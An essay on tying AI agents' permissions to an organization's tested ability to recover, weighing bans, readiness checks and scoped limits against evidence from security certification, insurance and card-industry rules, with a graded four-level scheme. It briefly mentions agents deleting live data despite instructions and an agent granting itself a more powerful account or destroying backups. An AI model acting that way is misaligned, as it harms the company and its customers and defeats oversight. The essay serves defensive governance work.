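The most cautious position is to give agents no broad permissions for now. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies take this position, advising that agents be used only for low-risk tasks. One reason they give is that current security tests for agents reproduce only part of real working conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people increase as users give up more control. It opposes building agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints, and prefers systems that leave people some control. An agent that could delete every database, but only through a fixed set of commands, would have broad permissions without being fully autonomous in this sense.

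A second position is to grant permissions on proof of readiness. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes something similar for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. Agents would get standing permissions based on facts about them that others can verify, such as a current safety certificate, and would lose those permissions automatically if the facts changed. The Cloud Security Alliance looks at the organization instead, and lists mass credential rotation and immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked at Hugging Face. A readiness check combines the two ideas by making the agent's permissions depend on the organization's tested ability to recover.

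The third position relies on limiting what the agent itself can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for permissions that fit the current task, isolated execution, and explicit authorization for anything outside that scope. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) responds similarly to calls for a ban, saying that the agents it wants to admit would act within a delegated scope and with authenticated credentials.

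These positions overlap, since the six agencies also want isolation, human approval and tested incident response. They differ on what a company should do if it wants to let an agent take an action that could stop the business. It could refuse, trust the limits on the agent, or first find out how long recovery would take.

### The case for a condition

The argument for a readiness check has four premises:

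1. Nobody can rule out a serious agent failure in advance.
2. Broad permissions make such a failure more damaging.
3. The capacity to recover reduces the loss.
4. Organizations overrate that capacity until they test it.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Agents have deleted live data despite written instructions, and people approve nearly all the actions they are asked to review. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, states that agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their capabilities. Human administrators also make serious mistakes, as a GitLab engineer did in 2017, but the premise doesn't require agents to be worse than people.

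The second premise is close to true by definition, because an account that can delete 200 things can do more harm than one that can delete 12. But broad permissions can also prevent losses. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, found that the speed of installing security updates was consistently among the two best predictors of whether an organization would have an incident. An agent that can update every server within an hour of a fix might therefore prevent more damage than it causes. The premise still holds, but a complete ban would give up this possible benefit.

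Recovery capacity clearly reduces losses from outages and deleted data. One of the 18 studies, by the security firms Arete and Cyentia, found that ransomware victims with backups were about as likely to pay the ransom as those without. Among victims that could recover, 65% paid, compared with 84% of those that couldn't. The review fairly calls the second result somewhat tautological, but the contrast between the two results still suggests that having backups doesn't guarantee being able to restore from them.

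The most striking evidence for the fourth premise comes from Fenix24, whose clients mostly expected to recover within two days and almost never did. Those clients had all suffered serious attacks, so they may have been worse prepared than most. The UK technology ministry's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024) covers ordinary organizations. Cyber Essentials is a government scheme that certifies five basic security controls. Organizations that had never held the certificate were about as confident in their security as those that had, but some certified organizations said the process had shown them weaknesses they hadn't known about. These findings concern prevention, though there's no obvious reason organizations would judge their ability to recover any better.

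All four premises seem sound, but they support testing more directly than they support a ban on untested organizations. A condition is worthwhile only if the losses it prevents outweigh its drawbacks.

### What faster recovery is worth

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of an event that stops its business, and each day of downtime costs $1 million. Its expected yearly loss is:

chance × days of downtime × cost per day

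| Yearly chance | Expected loss with 30-day recovery | Expected loss with 5-day recovery | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $600,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 4%, if agents double the chance | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

A 30-day outage would cost $30 million, a realistic figure for a very bad incident. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that the costliest tenth of cyber incidents in 2024 averaged more than $28 million.

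If getting recovery down to five days costs $700,000 a year in drills, staff and spare servers, it is worth the money at a 4% chance but not at 2%. The agent also adds $600,000 to the expected loss of the company that recovers slowly and only $100,000 to that of the company that recovers quickly. If the agent saves $300,000 a year in staff time, only the company that recovers quickly should use it.

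Nobody has measured whether agents double the chance of a severe event. They might lower it by installing updates sooner. If the chance is 1%, faster recovery would save $250,000.

The calculation also treats every day of downtime as equally expensive, but a company may cope for two days with paper and phone calls, then start losing customers permanently. The calculation leaves out bankruptcy too. A company that couldn't survive a $30 million loss should be willing to pay more than $500,000 a year to avoid one.

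### Do required controls reduce losses?

No study appears to have examined a rule that ties permissions to tested recovery. The closest evidence comes from security certificates, insurance conditions and the rules for handling payment cards.

Cyber Essentials has the most impressive figures. According to DSIT, organizations with the certificate made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. In a later speech, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the figure at 92% and called it proof that the scheme improves security. But The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organizations held the certificate. Those few are probably unusual in other ways. DSIT concedes that certified organizations may already have been more security-minded, and most of them thought they would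 have adopted the controls anyway.

This selection effect could be large enough to explain the whole difference. For example, careful companies might have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones 5%, whether or not they are certified. If every certified company is careful but only a fifth of the others are, the uncertified group's rate is 4.2%. The certified companies would then make 76% fewer claims than the uncertified ones.

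Claims are also an imperfect measure of incidents. Assured (2025) reports on a UK government study in which eligible policyholders rarely claimed because they didn't think it worthwhile. Some certified organizations may have even less reason to claim, because the free insurance that smaller organizations get with the certificate pays at most £25,000, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, which runs the scheme.

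A fairer comparison might use organizations that had little choice about getting certified. About 35% of certified organizations told DSIT that they first got the certificate mainly because government contracts required it. The claims figures don't separate this group from those that chose to certify.

Insurers' conditions change what companies spend on security. In a 2024 survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, 76% of companies had increased their security spending in order to apply for cyber insurance. It's less clear that the conditions reduce losses. Trout and colleagues note that the best quarter of US cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market as a whole, and partly credit the controls those insurers require. But the insurers were ranked by that same share, so the best quarter would have paid out less whatever the cause. The gap between the best and worst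 quarters widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware surged in 2020, which better supports their view, though careful insurers may simply have chosen safer customers.

The review *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how an organization implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. In Marsh's insurance data, the second login factor that protected individual Microsoft accounts so well had the smallest effect of eleven controls, perhaps because companies had introduced it unevenly. These findings count against a readiness check that only confirms that backups exist. A timed restore should be a better check because it measures how well the backups work, though the review didn't cover any such rule.

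Card companies require every business that accepts their cards to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) reports that only 32.4% of organizations fully complied in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023, a drop it attributes to preparations for a new version of the standard. The penalties are small for a large business, reportedly $5,000 to $100,000 a month, and the banks that enforce the standard risk losing the customers they punish.

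Park and Hastings also find that laws with stronger enforcement have higher compliance, but this comparison isn't reliable. For two of the three laws, they estimate compliance from how few organizations received a penalty, so a law would appear to have perfect compliance if its regulator never penalized anyone.

Companies that comply with the card standard seem to have fewer breaches. Vijayan (2015) reports that no breached company in a Verizon study was fully compliant at the time of its breach. This isn't conclusive, because most companies don't comply at any given moment, and investigators probably look harder for faults after a breach. The council that runs the standard has even argued that a breached company can't have been compliant, which would mean that no evidence could count against the standard.

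A change in liability produced a clearer result. From October 2015, US card networks made shops pay for certain kinds of card fraud if they hadn't installed chip card terminals. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, says that use of chip cards then rose significantly. Debit card fraud losses as a share of spending fell by about 28% in 2016, according to Security Magazine's *Debit Fraud Loss Rates Decline After Chip Cards Introduced* (2017). Selection is less of a problem here because the rule applied to careful and careless shops alike. But criminals adapted, and Digital Transactions' *Two Years on, EMV Does Its Job Cutting POS Fraud* reports that online and identity fraud rose while fraud in shops declined.

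A similar rule for agents could make a company pay for its customers' losses unless it had recently passed a recovery test. This would have mattered to the car rental firms that depended on PocketOS. It would matter less to a company whose agent harms only its own business, because that company already bears the loss.

### Objections

These controls are worth having even without agents, so a general duty to test recovery would be better where a regulator can impose one, as the EU has for banks. Elsewhere, a request for broad permissions is a good time to insist on a test, because the company can withhold the permissions until the test is done. The agent may also change whether the controls are worth the money, as it did for the company deciding whether to spend $700,000.

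*Small organizations can't afford it.* The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* says the scheme stopped at five controls partly because each addition would have made certification harder and more expensive. A readiness check has the same problem. For a company that loses $20,000 a day while its systems are down, cutting recovery from 30 days to five saves only $10,000 a year on average if the yearly chance of needing to recover is 2%. That wouldn't pay for a large drill, but a small company has much less to restore, and a hosting provider could offer a standard restore test to all its customers. Companies that still can't afford a test can use agents with narrower permissions.

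The most serious objection is that checklists reward paperwork, and there is good evidence for it. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches. Security spending reduced breaches over time only at hospitals that appeared to have made new technology part of their daily work. At the rest, which tended to be smaller, adoption seemed to be mostly for show. The researchers couldn't observe this directly, so they inferred it from the pattern of breaches and the type of hospital. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a separate study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance made no difference to actual security at hospitals with mature security operations.

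The best answer is to measure results. Trout and colleagues compare this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. A company can still cheat by rehearsing the recovery of one easy service, so somebody else should choose the service and the day.

Good recovery will probably make people somewhat more reckless. In the worked example, though, a company that recovers in five days would have to let the chance of a severe event rise from 2% to 12% before its expected loss returned to $600,000, and that much extra carelessness seems unlikely. Recklessness is a stronger concern for harm that rebuilding can't reverse, because any extra carelessness then adds to the loss.

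Fast recovery doesn't reduce the harm from disclosed data. If the severe event has a 2% chance of happening in a year and also leaks customer records at a cost of $10 million, the leak adds $200,000 to the expected yearly loss, however fast the company recovers. Access to private data therefore needs a separate condition. This could be the "rule of two" that Trout and colleagues describe, which allows an agent at most two parts of the lethal trifecta and treats significant internal changes as equivalent to outside communication. Passing a recovery test shouldn't exempt an agent from this rule.

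*Strict requirements will push staff to use unapproved agents.* The engineer gave the ferry agent an administrator account because the proper route was annoying, and a three-month approval process would tempt many others to do the same. Little public evidence seems to exist on how often this happens with agents. A company can reduce the temptation by making the tests for modest permissions quick. It also has to limit its employees' own accounts, since an unapproved agent will usually run with those. A readiness check might even speed up adoption at some companies by easing their worries about errors. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of such worries.

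*Agents could help build the missing capacity.* They could map which services depend on each other, search for forgotten keys and write rebuild scripts. A rule that banned all agents until this work was finished would be self-defeating. But these jobs need only read access and an isolated environment for testing the scripts, so a company can allow them long before it grants broad permissions.

### A graded check, as an illustration

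Several of these replies require more than one level of permission. The illustrative scheme below grades permissions by how much an agent could destroy, unlike *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by how independently they act. The pass marks are assumptions for a medium-sized company, and any real company would have to replace them with figures based on its own losses.

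| Level | What the agent may do | Test | Pass mark | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only access | Read the logs and settings of named systems | Staff try 20 forbidden actions with the agent's credential, then revoke it | All 20 fail, and the credential stops working within 15 minutes | Every 12 months |
| 2. One live service | Change or delete that service's servers and data | Staff restore the service in an isolated environment | It works within 8 hours, with at most 1 hour of data missing | Every 6 months |
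| 3. Many live services | Change or delete most live systems | With all agents off, staff rebuild the essential services from nothing and replace every credential the agent could read | Services work within 5 days, and no old credential works after 24 hours | Every 12 months, with one service restored each quarter |
| 4. Identities and backups | Manage accounts, keys and ordinary backups | As for level 3, but staff treat the login service and all ordinary backups as lost and replace every credential in the company | Logins work within 24 hours and essential services within 5 days, and no old credential works after 72 hours | Every 6 months |

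A company that misses a retest would drop a level until it passes. It should also retest when it changes the agent's model or permissions. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the next yearly retest, and their owners would probably have given them more to do.

The four preconditions matter to different degrees at each level:

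| Level | Scoped identity | Mass rotation | Immutable infrastructure and backups | Tested clean rebuild | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential | Substitute: remove all other credentials within the agent's reach | Not needed | Not needed | The company's own security staff |
| 2 | Essential | Substitute: short-lived credentials, plus a way to replace the service's own keys | Substitute: ordinary backups in a separate account | Substitute: a tested restore of the one service | Staff from another team, or a major customer |
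| 3 | Essential | Essential for everything the agent could read | Locked backups essential; scripts that reinstall servers can replace immutable servers | Essential | An outside auditor |
| 4 | Essential for switching the agent off, but no longer limits the damage much | Essential for the whole company | Essential | Essential | An auditor who watches the test, and the insurer |

Scoped identity is the only precondition essential at every level, and it's the easiest to test. Its value drops at level 4 because an agent that manages accounts could create a more powerful account for itself.

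Even a company that passes the level 4 test should keep some things away from the agent, including the agent's own permissions, the locked backups and the emergency administrator account. Otherwise, the agent could destroy the means of recovery the company had just tested. Most companies would probably do better to refuse level 4 altogether and let the agent propose changes for a person to approve. The six agencies' caution seems right at level 4, but it seems excessive at level 2 if the company can restore the service in an afternoon.

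Level 1 also carries risk, since an agent can leak data with only read access. The rule of two, or something like it, would apply at every level.

### Who could verify the result

A company can run the first two tests itself, but it has an incentive to grade itself generously. Cyber Essentials offers a verified self-assessment and a more demanding version in which outsiders test the systems. A readiness check could similarly accept verified self-assessment at its lower levels and require outside testing at its upper levels.

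Auditors already certify organizations against several AI standards. Trout and colleagues compare four of the main standards and frameworks. ISO 42001 mostly concerns how an organization manages AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance without a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has detailed technical controls. AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that requires set scores in performance tests, which auditors repeat every quarter. Trout and two co-authors work for the company that maintains AIUC-1, though they disclose this and list the standard's drawbacks. AIUC-1's tests examine how the agent behaves, so an auditor would need a different test to find out whether a company using the agent could rebuild its login service.

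Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them, much as the banks that enforce the card standard depend on the shops they supervise. Insurers have a better incentive because they lose money if a customer recovers slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) adds that insurers are among the few who can use claims to see how security controls relate to outcomes. Most cyber policies already focus on managing the consequences of an incident, so a recovery test would suit them.

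So far, insurers have only partly used this position. They require basic controls, but Pain and Romanosky report that insurers still struggle to tell safer customers from riskier ones. Only about 10% of small and medium-sized companies worldwide have cyber insurance. Many insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that won't pay for an agent's mistakes has no reason to check whether the company can recover from them. A few specialist insurers do cover AI failures, for up to $50 million, which would be enough to cover the 30-day outage in the worked example.

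Customers may have the most influence over companies that no regulator covers. In DSIT's survey, a third of the contracts that certified organizations had signed in the previous year required the certificate. It is uncertain whether these requirements reduce incidents. The minister said organizations that require the certificate have fewer incidents through their suppliers, but only 8% of certified organizations told DSIT they had noticed a reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

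Most customers can't inspect a supplier's backups, and a certificate doesn't show how long a recovery took. A car rental firm choosing booking software could instead ask for an auditor's record of the last restore, with the date, the amount of data and the hours from deletion to working service.
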